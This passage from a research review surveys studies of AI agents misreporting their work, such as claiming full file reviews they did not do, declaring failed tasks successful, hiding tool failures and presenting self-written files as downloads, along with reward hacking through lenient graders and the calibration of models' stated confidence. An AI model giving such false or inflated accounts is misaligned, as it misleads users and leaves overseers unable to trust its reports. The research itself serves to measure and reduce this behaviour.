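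The count of false claims is probably too low, because a file counts as opened even if the agent read only one line of it. Among the runs that opened every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. In another run that opened every file, GPT-5.6-sol reported that it had read all 240 proofs when it had read only 57% of their lines.

### Missed defects and helper agents

Unopened files matter to the user if they contain something important. The next table shows how often agents failed to report a planted defect.

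| Type of run | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Every file opened | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Omission | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Explicit overclaim | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |
| Admission | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file, mainly because they hadn't read the relevant lines. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the lines needed to identify them, and only 1.8% otherwise. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed even more, partly because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were hard to spot. But their users knew the review was incomplete and could have asked for more.

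Smyth and colleagues also tested whether agents report more accurately when they have help. In 1,200 further runs with six Claude and GPT models, they either required or prohibited subagents. With subagents, the average share of files opened rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

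Despite that increase, the total number of misleading reports fell with subagents, from 276 to 183 out of 600 in each condition, because far fewer reviews were incomplete. The remaining gaps may also have been smaller and easier to overlook. Subagents made agents more thorough but not more likely to disclose a remaining gap.

These rates come from deliberately demanding tasks. The researchers used large folders with scattered evidence partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaiming, so an agent with three files to read will probably overclaim much less often. They developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus.

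### Failed tasks that agents report as successes

An agent can also claim success on a task it failed. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) looked for such cases in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with eight models. The benchmark checks whether the company's database ends up in the right state, and in 1,730 of the conversations it did not. Advani searched the agent's last message in each of these for phrases indicating success, such as "successfully", or failure, such as "I cannot".

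Agents claimed success in 45% to 48% of the airline and retail tasks they failed. Across all failures, the rate ranged by model from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. A phrase search identified these claims, and a manual check of 200 conversations agreed with it in 91.5% of cases.

False success is broader than overclaiming. If an agent issues a refund for the wrong amount and says the refund went through, that counts as a false success. A faulty answer key, which Rabanser and colleagues encountered on simulated airline tasks, would also make some true reports count as false.

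On telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system, agents claimed success in only 3% of their failures. Advani suggests that an independent check may discourage false claims, but notes that telecom is the only set of tasks with such a check and may differ in other ways.

In a second benchmark, AppWorld, agents operate personal apps and record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. They recorded success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs that Advani analyzed. This measure does not rely on phrases, but the models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are much older. The figure also excludes runs that ended without a recorded result and agent designs that always record success.

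Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks that couldn't be completed as requested because tools were broken, files were missing or files didn't contain the answer. When the agent couldn't open the file it needed, Kimi K2 failed to report the problem in 97.5% of cases and GPT-4.1, the best model on this type of task, in 27.5%. In another type of task, where the right file was unreadable but a similarly named one was available, GLM-4.5 answered from the substitute without saying so 90% of the time. Some agents that couldn't download a document wrote one themselves and presented it as the download.

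Some of these tasks required a fixed answer format, such as multiple choice, which the researchers found made concealment much more common. An agent that must return a single letter has little room to explain that it couldn't open the file. OverclaimBench avoids this problem because its tasks are possible and agents write their reports without a fixed format.

### Reports in everyday coding work

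In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 work reports from developers' own conversations with coding agents, rather than from tests. Each report came from a different session, chosen at random from a public collection called SWE-chat. They compared every claim with the preceding conversation and tool output. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the record supported, and 100 of these had two or more such claims.

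To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, the researchers separately collected 339 claims that the agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them.

| Type of claim | Share of the 339 claims |
|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% |
| Misreported observations, such as a wrong count or test result | 13.3% |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% |
| Evidence credited to the wrong source, object or version | 8.3% |

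Some claims belong to more than one category. Claims that misstate which actions the agent took make up only 3.8%. Usually the agent did some work and then exaggerated what it had achieved. In one session, an agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work to a shared repository and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong place, so the developer's request was unfinished.

This collection probably overrepresents failures that users can easily see. A developer notices when a feature doesn't work, but may never learn that an agent skipped a file. When users did notice a problem, dealing with it took 4.3 more messages from them on average.

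*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied a larger set of 20,574 coding sessions, using a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of these, the agent had misreported its own work. Because this is a share of complaints rather than of reports, it isn't comparable with the 37.24% above. The two projects also overlap, because Yang and colleagues drew their 339 disputed claims from episodes that Tang and colleagues had identified.

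Complaints became less frequent over the study period (February 2025 to April 2026), but misreporting made up a growing share of them. Agents could still have misreported their work less often, if other errors fell faster. The trend is also weaker than it appears, because misreporting is more common in command-line sessions than in code editors, and the later data had a larger share of command-line sessions. When Tang and colleagues analyzed the two settings separately, they found no statistically significant rise in either.

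There is also evidence of this problem outside coding logs. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' complaints about agents, found that 679 cases (10.3%) involved agents misreporting their actions.

AI companies now look for this behavior. According to Smyth and colleagues, the 2026 system cards for Anthropic's Claude 5 models, which describe the models' testing and known problems, include scores for "false completion claims". In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic also acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors in coding traffic. The companies can measure false reports and try to reduce them without establishing what a model believed.

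### Mistakes, failures to check and claims an agent could have known were false

A false report can be an honest mistake. One agent in Yang and colleagues' collection wrote a filter to hide certain saved sessions, ran tests that passed, and reported that the filter worked. The tests gave the agent some evidence for this claim, but the claim was false because the agent had missed a condition under which the program skipped a step the filter needed.

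Other agents fail to check their claims. One agent in the same collection tested a plugin with a stand-in for the program it was supposed to work with, then told the user that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung when the user next tried it. The agent had reason to be unsure but no evidence that its claim was false.

Claude Sonnet 5's claim to have read 240 proofs is harder to excuse, because the agent's own record contradicted it. In a similar example from *AgentDecept* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota while cleaning up a Gmail account, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted all the eligible threads.

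An agent can have grounds to know that its claim is false without actually knowing it. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares agents' success claims with regraded results, which can show that a report was false but not that the agent knew. In ordinary sessions, the reason for a false report is often unclear. Tang and colleagues couldn't determine it in about 48% of the misreporting cases.

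Smyth and colleagues found that agents claimed a full review about equally often after reading under 10% of the material and after reading almost everything. This suggests that most overclaims are not counting errors, since those should occur mainly when an agent has missed only a few files. Some individual cases could still be counting errors. In one OverclaimBench run, Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of 221 files and said it had read all of them, and it may have lost track of what it had read.

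Agents can also read what they expect instead of what is written. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step, it sometimes restated the step correctly and then approved the proof. In those runs, it also reported that every step had a justification, though the faulty step was the only one without any. The model may have recognized a familiar argument and not checked the version it was given, even though it had read the text containing the error.

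If agents misreport mainly because they don't realize something has failed, telling them should help. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents reported a tool failure honestly when they received a clear signal of it. Overall, when a tool failed, agents made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt, and most of these cases occurred when the tool's response didn't indicate the failure. But Guo and colleagues gave agents broken tools that returned error messages, and many agents still didn't mention the failure, so ignorance can't explain those results.

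*DecepEval* (2026) describes agents that recognized a problem and then left it out of their reports. In one case, an agent whose instructions urged it to report success couldn't access a system it needed to check. It correctly noted that it hadn't completed the verification, then reported the job as finished. Agents gave deceptive reports more often under such pressure than under neutral instructions, so these cases show that an agent can misreport a problem it has just identified, but not how often it does so without pressure.

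### Asking the agent afterwards

Agents often give a more accurate account of their work when asked directly. Ryan Greenblatt describes this in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 Redwood Research essay based mainly on his work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks. The agent added new versions of most functions, but the program kept using the old ones, so the existing tests passed without testing the new functions. The agent's report made this sound like a deliberate choice to keep the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually made the conversion, it said it hadn't.

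OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to answer such questions in a separate confession. In the five tests for made-up information reported in *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, the model made something up in about 42% of cases and confessed in about 93% of those. It also confessed in about 21% of the cases where it had made nothing up. A confession was therefore useful but not fully reliable evidence of an error. The model also can't confess to an error it doesn't recognize.

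If an agent admits when asked that it didn't do the work, that doesn't prove it knew this when it wrote its report. The question may prompt it to check its record for the first time, or it may just agree with a user who sounds doubtful. In Bui's experiments, a vague complaint lowered models' confidence in correct work about as much as in incorrect work. Greenblatt similarly thinks Opus 4.5's explanations for stopping early may be little more informative than another model's interpretation of the same transcript.

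### Greenblatt's explanation

Greenblatt argues that training has taught models to make their work look successful. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for work that receives a good grade. If a task is hard to check, a convincing but incomplete answer can get the same grade as a complete one, or a better grade than an incomplete answer that lists its gaps. Over many tasks, the model learns to skip parts that are hard to check and to leave out of its report that it skipped them.

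He suspects the behavior comes from a mixture of habits that worked in training, supported by motivated reasoning, and doesn't think the models are carrying out a deliberate plan to deceive. He also notes that he uses models on unusually difficult tasks with little supervision, and that some of what he sees may be lack of ability.

The best direct evidence that training can encourage models to misreport their work comes from o3. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed the model's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. Yang and colleagues describe a related case in which a model trained to simulate software environments learned to add assurances of success to its output. The assurances raised its scores from a judging model without making its simulations more accurate.

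Advani shows that automated graders can mistake failure for success, as this explanation requires. Five models judged whether customer-service agents had succeeded, and none distinguished false successes from real ones with an AUROC above 0.65, even with the full task specification. They tended to treat confident closing messages as evidence of success. A simple classifier based on word patterns reached 0.83 on new tasks, so the conversations contained information that the judges didn't use. The experiment doesn't show that companies train their models with graders this weak.

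Evidence is mixed on whether agents make more false reports on harder tasks. Greenblatt sees overclaiming mostly on large tasks that are hard to check. OverclaimBench fits this, as does a finding by the evaluation group METR, cited by Smyth and colleagues, that agents cheat more on its hardest tasks. In AppWorld, however, agents falsely reported success in 88% of their failures on the easiest tasks and 70% on the hardest. Those figures count only failures, and the models are old.

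Results from Qwen3-Max-Thinking give some support to the idea of motivated reasoning. The model had the highest rate of false success on the customer-service tasks, and Advani found that its written reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had. A model that simply reasons badly could produce the same text.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may have taught models to announce completion without ever rewarding a false claim. This could happen if training tasks were easy enough that models always did the work they reported. The habit would then become visible only on longer tasks, where finishing takes more effort. Greenblatt's explanation requires graders that rewarded false claims, whereas this one requires only that training contained too few cases where an honest report would have differed from a false one.

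OpenAI says it reduced o3's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. This could mean that other parts of training still reward apparent success, or that learning to admit that a task is impossible doesn't teach a model to admit that it stopped early. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train similar models, some with graders that check the record of the work and some with graders that don't, and compare their reports.

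When he wrote the essay, Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problem would be greatly reduced within a year on tasks like his, and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. He expected similar behavior to continue on work that is very hard to check.

### False reports and accurate odds

OverclaimBench compares agents' reports of their work with what they did, but it doesn't collect their estimates of how likely they are to have succeeded. A model that misreports its work may still be able to judge its chances of success. An agent that has opened one proof out of 240 could claim to have read them all and still answer "5%" if someone asked for the chance that it had found every defect. If Greenblatt is right, training has mainly affected what models volunteer about their work, and a direct question about the odds might get a more accurate answer than the report.

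Researchers could test this by asking each OverclaimBench agent, before it writes its report, to estimate the probability that it has opened every file. They could then check the transcript to see which files it opened. If an agent gave a low estimate and then claimed full coverage, that would be much stronger evidence that it knew the claim was false than the claim alone. A high estimate from an agent that had skipped files would suggest that it had misjudged its own work.

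In Kaddour and colleagues' experiments, separate judging agents were also overconfident, even though they had not done the work themselves, so overconfidence can't come entirely from agents exaggerating their own work.

False reports can make later estimates worse. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent resuming a long task in a new session depends on records of what earlier agents did. Greenblatt has seen agents get important facts wrong, apparently because another agent's output misled them. If an agent reads a false report that another agent checked all 221 files of a payments service, it will probably overestimate the chance that the service is safe to release, even if its estimates are usually accurate.

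## Whether larger and newer models are better calibrated

Some early evidence suggests that overconfidence will fade as models improve. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that larger models were nearly always better calibrated. When Barkan and colleagues tested models on Python tasks, more capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

A model's overconfidence gap can shrink because it succeeds more often or because it states lower odds. The difference shows on tasks the model still can't do. If it has only become more accurate, it will be as overconfident on those tasks as before. It will be less overconfident only if it has also learned to state low odds when its chances are poor.

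### Fifteen models on 200 private questions

ffrench-Constant and colleagues kept the questions of their test, ConfidenceBench, private so that no model could have trained on them. There are 50 questions of each of four kinds:

- spatial puzzles, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it
- calculations with several steps
- exact words from well-known books
- facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day

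Each model answered the questions three times, choosing one of four options and stating the probability that it was right. The last column of the table gives the Brier score the model would have gotten by stating its average accuracy as the probability on every question, which is the best score a constant estimate can get.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Best constant estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
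| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 72.1% | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
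| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |

Larger models scored better than smaller ones in the same family. Each Opus model beat the Sonnet model of about the same date, both Gemini Pro models beat the smaller Gemini model of their generation, and GPT-5 beat Mini and Nano. But with low reasoning effort, GPT-5 scored 0.141, worse than both smaller models. Refusals also complicate the GPT-5 comparison. Nano gave no usable answer to 18.7% of the questions, mostly because it declined to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers scored each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, which is penalized much less than a confident error.

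Newer models also did better within each Claude line, and the newer Gemini Pro model did better than the older one. The researchers conclude that newer models are not always better calibrated, but their only example is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which did worse than both Gemini 2.5 models. It is the smaller of the two Gemini 3.1 models tested, so its size could explain the result.

Accuracy accounts for only part of the improvement. Sonnet 4 did slightly worse than the best constant estimate, while Sonnet 4.6 beat it by 0.069. Opus 4.1 beat it by 0.029 and Opus 4.6 by 0.079. The newer models must have become better at giving high estimates to right answers and low estimates to wrong ones. Models with the same accuracy can also score very differently, as Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano did.

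Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. But low confidence is easy on some ConfidenceBench questions, because a model can tell from the wording alone that it can't know the answer, such as the color of a kiosk. Even Flash-Lite, which was severely overconfident on the spatial and book questions, was slightly underconfident on these. A model can rarely tell so easily that a coding task is beyond its abilities.

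The human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, came close to the best models. Another person might have scored quite differently, so the test can't show how models compare with people in general.

### Confidence that stays the same as accuracy rises

Small models can become better calibrated without becoming more cautious. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers grade-school science, and TruthfulQA, which includes wrong options that match common misconceptions. The models gave an answer and a confidence rating in the same reply. The table shows the results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models.

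| Parameters | Science: accuracy / ECE / AUROC | TruthfulQA: accuracy / ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% / 0.497 / 0.522 | 22.4% / 0.631 / 0.477 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% / 0.210 / 0.492 | 42.9% / 0.412 / 0.495 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% / 0.229 / 0.554 | 59.0% / 0.389 / 0.537 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% / 0.043 / 0.579 | 69.2% / 0.211 / 0.581 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% / 0.023 / 0.655 | 78.5% / 0.129 / 0.629 |

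Larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy rose toward a level of confidence that hardly changed. On the science test, calibration error fell from 0.497 to 0.023, but the median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests. The lower error therefore doesn't show a large gain in self-knowledge.

Suppose a model estimates a 90% chance of success on every task. If its actual success rate is *a*, the gap between its confidence and its success rate is 0.9 − *a*, and its Brier score is (0.9 − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*). The next table shows an invented series of such models.

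| | Success rate | Gap | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 30% | +60 points | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Better model, same test | 60% | +30 points | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Strong model, same test | 88% | +2 points | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Strong model, harder test | 40% | +50 points | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The strong model appears almost perfectly calibrated on the first test, and its Brier score is close to the best on ConfidenceBench. But its confidence doesn't distinguish its successes from its failures, and on the harder test it is almost as overconfident as the weak model was on the first.

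Shen's results fit this prediction. Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters answered 72.6% of the science questions correctly but only 41.2% of the TruthfulQA questions, a difference of 31 points. Its ECE was 0.224 on the science questions and 0.541 on TruthfulQA, a difference of 32 points.

Discrimination improved with size in the Qwen models, but not in every family. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 answered 89.2% of the science questions correctly, but its AUROC on them was only 0.509, compared with 0.640 on TruthfulQA.

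To test whether the confidence ratings were good enough to use, Shen looked for a threshold above which a model could answer without human review, with 95% certainty that at most 20% of those answers would be wrong. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and test had such a threshold, and none did when the limit was 10%. The largest Qwen model could answer 99.8% of the science questions on its own, but mostly because it got 92% of them right. On TruthfulQA it could answer 43.6% of the questions on its own, with an error rate of 14.2% compared with 21.5% overall, so its confidence did help to identify errors there.

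A fixed level of confidence can't explain the best results on ConfidenceBench. With an accuracy of 76%, Opus 4.6 could not have scored below 0.182 by giving the same confidence for every answer, but it scored 0.103. The models Shen tested are small and mostly date from 2024 and early 2025, so larger models might adjust their confidence more than those did.

### Calibration on Humanity's Last Exam

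*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions that has been a standard test for leading models since early 2025. Phan, Gatti and colleagues asked models for an answer and a confidence rating between 0% and 100%. They measured calibration with a root-mean-square error, which is similar to ECE but gives more weight to large differences between confidence and accuracy.

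Like ECE, this error is at least as large as the overconfidence gap, so adding it to a model's accuracy gives an upper limit on the model's average stated confidence. The table's February 2026 results are Scale AI's, as listed in the wiki article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The last three results come from the late 2026 leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Upper limit on average confidence |
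|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2025 paper) | 2.7% | 89 | 92% |
| o1 (2025 paper) | 8.0% | 83 | 91% |
| o3-mini (2025 paper, text questions only) | 13.4% | 80 | 93% |
| Kimi K2.5 (February 2026) | 24.4% | 67 | 91% |
| GPT-5 Pro (February 2026) | 31.6% | 49 | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 34.4% | 46 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (February 2026) | 45.9% | 50 | 96% |
| Most accurate model (late 2026) | 54.8% | 39 | 94% |
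| Second most accurate (late 2026) | 46.5% | 20 | 67% |
| Third most accurate (late 2026) | 46.4% | 51 | 97% |

From GPT-4o to the most accurate model of late 2026, accuracy rose by 52 points and calibration error fell by 50. This would happen if average confidence had stayed about the same, but the figures don't prove that it did, because they give only an upper limit on average confidence.

Some models are clearly less overconfident than others. The second and third models on the leaderboard are almost equally accurate, but one has a calibration error of 20 and the other 51. Another model is right only 20.3% of the time and has a calibration error of 34, so its average stated confidence can't have been more than about 54%. It is better calibrated than the most accurate model, though it gets far fewer questions right.

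The earliest results probably exaggerate overconfidence. To build the test, Phan and colleagues tried questions on the leading models of the time and rejected those the models could answer. If a model is right on 70% of the questions where it states 90% confidence, removing most of the questions it got right will make it look much more overconfident. Later models make different mistakes, so the selection affects them less, which may explain part of the fall in calibration error.

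Wrong answer keys also make models look overconfident. An independent investigation by FutureHouse suggested that about 30% of the test's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The test's creators partly confirmed this and have since released a corrected version.

A lower calibration error also doesn't mean a model makes fewer things up. As *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out, a model that always answers wrongly and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error.

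### When accuracy stays level

If calibration improves mainly because accuracy rises, it should stop improving where accuracy doesn't rise. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) provides a test. Ten models judged whether a source text supported a claim and stated their confidence, across 2,700 examples. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported claims. The last column shows the calibration error after a warning about overconfidence.

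| Model | Balanced accuracy | Calibration error | With warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| o1 | 80.6% | 11.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.7% | 11.2% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.4% | 9.7% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.3% | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81.3% | 8.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.9% | 9.1% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81.5% | 10.2% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.7% | 17.7% | 12.9% |
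| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 13.1% | 11.9% |

Newer GPT and Claude models were no better calibrated than older ones, and accuracy was almost the same in every generation. Calibration improved only in the Gemini models, where accuracy also rose a little.

ConfidenceBench also tested the three Sonnet models. Accuracy rose from 57.8% for Sonnet 4 to 69.0% for Sonnet 4.6, and ECE fell from 0.169 to 0.096. In Hsiao's test, where their accuracy didn't change, their calibration error rose slightly. Either test alone could therefore mislead readers about whether newer Sonnet models are better calibrated.

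The warning told models that they had been consistently overconfident in the past and should look for reasons why they might be wrong. It reduced the calibration error of all ten models, by 1 to 7 percentage points. The five older models improved by 4.5 points on average and the five newer ones by 3.6. The warning also lowered the older models' accuracy by 0.7 points on average, but didn't reduce the newer models' accuracy. All the models could therefore lower their confidence when told to, but the newer ones were no more likely to do so unprompted.

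Models of the same generation can also differ greatly in calibration. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same questions and mildly overconfident on a harder version that buried the evidence. How a company trains its models may affect calibration more than how large or recent they are.

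### Estimates before command-line tasks

In the tests so far, models stated their confidence along with an answer. *Blind Spots* instead asked models to estimate their chances of success before attempting a task. It compared GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion parameters, with two models of 9 billion parameters, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B. It used a set of 100 easier command-line tasks and a set of 89 harder ones, and measured each model's true success rate with up to 32 attempts per task. The average estimates below are the success rates plus the published gaps.

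| Model | Easier tasks: estimated / succeeded / gap | Harder tasks: estimated / succeeded / gap |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% / 73% / 13 points | 77% / 62% / 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 77% / 55% / 22 points | 56% / 32% / 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% / 42% / 38 points | 63% / 22% / 41 points |

These models' confidence fell when the tasks got harder. Tmax-9B's success rate fell by about 24 points and its average estimate by about 22. For all three models, the estimates fell by at least four fifths as much as the success rates, so the gaps between them grew by only 2 or 3 points.

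The timing of the estimates may explain why these models adjusted to difficulty and Shen's didn't. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o's estimates hardly changed with difficulty when it had to answer the questions, but fell sharply when it didn't. The tasks and models also differ, so timing isn't the only possible explanation. Overconfidence doesn't always grow as fast as difficulty does.

GLM-5.2, the larger model, gave the highest estimates but had the smallest gap between estimated and actual success, because it succeeded much more often. On a task involving a web service with login tokens, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 each estimated an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

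Size can't explain the difference between the two small models, because Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training on command-line tasks. On the easier set, that training raised the success rate by 13 points and lowered the average estimate by 3. On the harder set, it raised the success rate by 10 points and lowered the average estimate by 7. Most of the improvement in calibration again came from greater ability, and the rest came from lower estimates.

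None of the three models predicted well which individual tasks it would succeed at. GLM-5.2's Brier score on the easier set was 0.21, slightly worse than the 0.20 it would have gotten by always stating its average success rate. The small models scored 0.30 and 0.40, compared with about 0.25 and 0.24 for a constant estimate. Subtracting each model's gap from its estimates would bring the three scores to about 0.19, 0.25 and 0.26, which is at best slightly better than a constant estimate. A correction that also adjusted the spread of the estimates might recover more information.

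### Whether discrimination improves

Larger models have a clearer advantage in judging finished work. In another *Blind Spots* experiment, Qwen3.5-9B attempted each task 32 times. Each of the three models then scored the attempts, and the researchers checked whether the attempt it scored highest had succeeded.

| Who chose the attempt | Success on easier tasks | Success on harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
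| Random choice | 42.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% | 35.8% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.4% | 37.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 64.6% | 44.0% |
| Perfect choice | 85.0% | 56.2% |

Because all 32 attempts are at the same task, recognizing easy tasks doesn't help a model judge which attempts succeeded. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B judged 31 of its 32 attempts successful when only one was, while GLM-5.2 picked out the one that worked. But GLM-5.2 was the only large model in the experiment, so its advantage may not come from size alone.

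A model that is better at telling which problems it can solve may still be overconfident. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra ranked open mathematical conjectures fairly well by how likely it was to resolve them, with an AUROC of 0.71. It resolved 6 of the 26 conjectures it gave at least a 70% chance of resolving, and 3 of the other 61. But its estimates averaged 62%, while its success rate was 10%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always stating 50%.

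Larger and newer models improve most reliably in accuracy, which accounts for much of their better calibration. They have become better at telling their successes from their failures on ConfidenceBench and when judging finished attempts, but Rabanser and colleagues found no such improvement on web-browsing and file-handling tasks. Restraint varies widely between models of similar ability and doesn't reliably increase with size or from one generation to the next. A small gap between confidence and accuracy on familiar tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model will recognize a task it is likely to fail.

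## Training models to state accurate odds

Models of similar ability differ widely in how overconfident they are, so training that makes a model more capable doesn't always make its stated odds accurate. The effect depends partly on what the training rewards.

### Rewarding success alone

In reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as math problems and code, a model usually gets a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A failed attempt scores no lower than "I don't know", so guessing is the better choice whenever it has any chance of success. Any odds the model states also don't affect its reward.

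Damani, Puri and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) that a model's stated odds rose under such a reward, even though it gives a model no reason to raise them. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from two paragraphs, after removing one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. During training, the model gave only its reasoning and an answer. The researchers asked for its confidence afterwards.

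After training, the model's accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and its ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. The ECE fell only because the model got more answers right. Its ECE of 0.37, Brier score of 0.37 and AUROC of 0.50 are exactly what a model with 63% accuracy would get by always stating 100% confidence. On six other sets of questions, its accuracy was 53.9% and its scores again matched those of a model that always states 100%. Before training, its average confidence on HotpotQA was at most about 93%, and its AUROC was 0.54.

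*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Cohere's research arm, Cohere Labs, reports the same pattern. Success-only training on math problems lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's AUROC from 0.64 to 0.50 and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 0.61 to 0.53. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also reports that such training makes models too confident in wrong answers.

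The damage is sometimes less severe. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave further success-only training to Qwen3-8B, which was already a reasoning model. Its AUROC on math barely changed (0.72 to 0.73), but its ECE on general reasoning rose from 0.47 to 0.52.

It isn't clear why confidence rises when the reward doesn't depend on it. Training may strengthen reasoning that commits to one answer, and the model may then state high odds for that answer. Damani and colleagues noticed that their model usually committed to an answer while reasoning, which inflated the probability it gave to the words of its final answer. They didn't test whether this also inflated its stated odds. When a grader can mistake a convincing failure for a success, as happened with o3, training can directly reward the model for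 appearing confident.

### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Developers also choose and promote models by their benchmark scores, and most benchmarks create the same incentive. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, shows that when a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, declining to answer is never the best response, however low the model's confidence. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others. If one says "I don't know" to the other 40 and the other guesses, the first scores 60 and the second ranks higher with an average of 64, despite giving an average of 36 wrong answers.

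The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench, gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might give partial credit, but its grading instructions could still rate an admission of ignorance below an answer that contains made-up facts. They therefore expect new tests for made-up facts to help little, because a model that does well on those tests would still score worse on the benchmarks that developers compete over.

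One proposal is to add a penalty for wrong answers to existing benchmarks and state it in each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% sure, because a wrong answer loses 9 points, a right one gains 1, and "I don't know" scores 0. For a threshold t, the penalty is t/(1 − t). Stating the threshold may matter as much as the penalty, because models seem to be better at following an explicit threshold than at working one out from the penalty.

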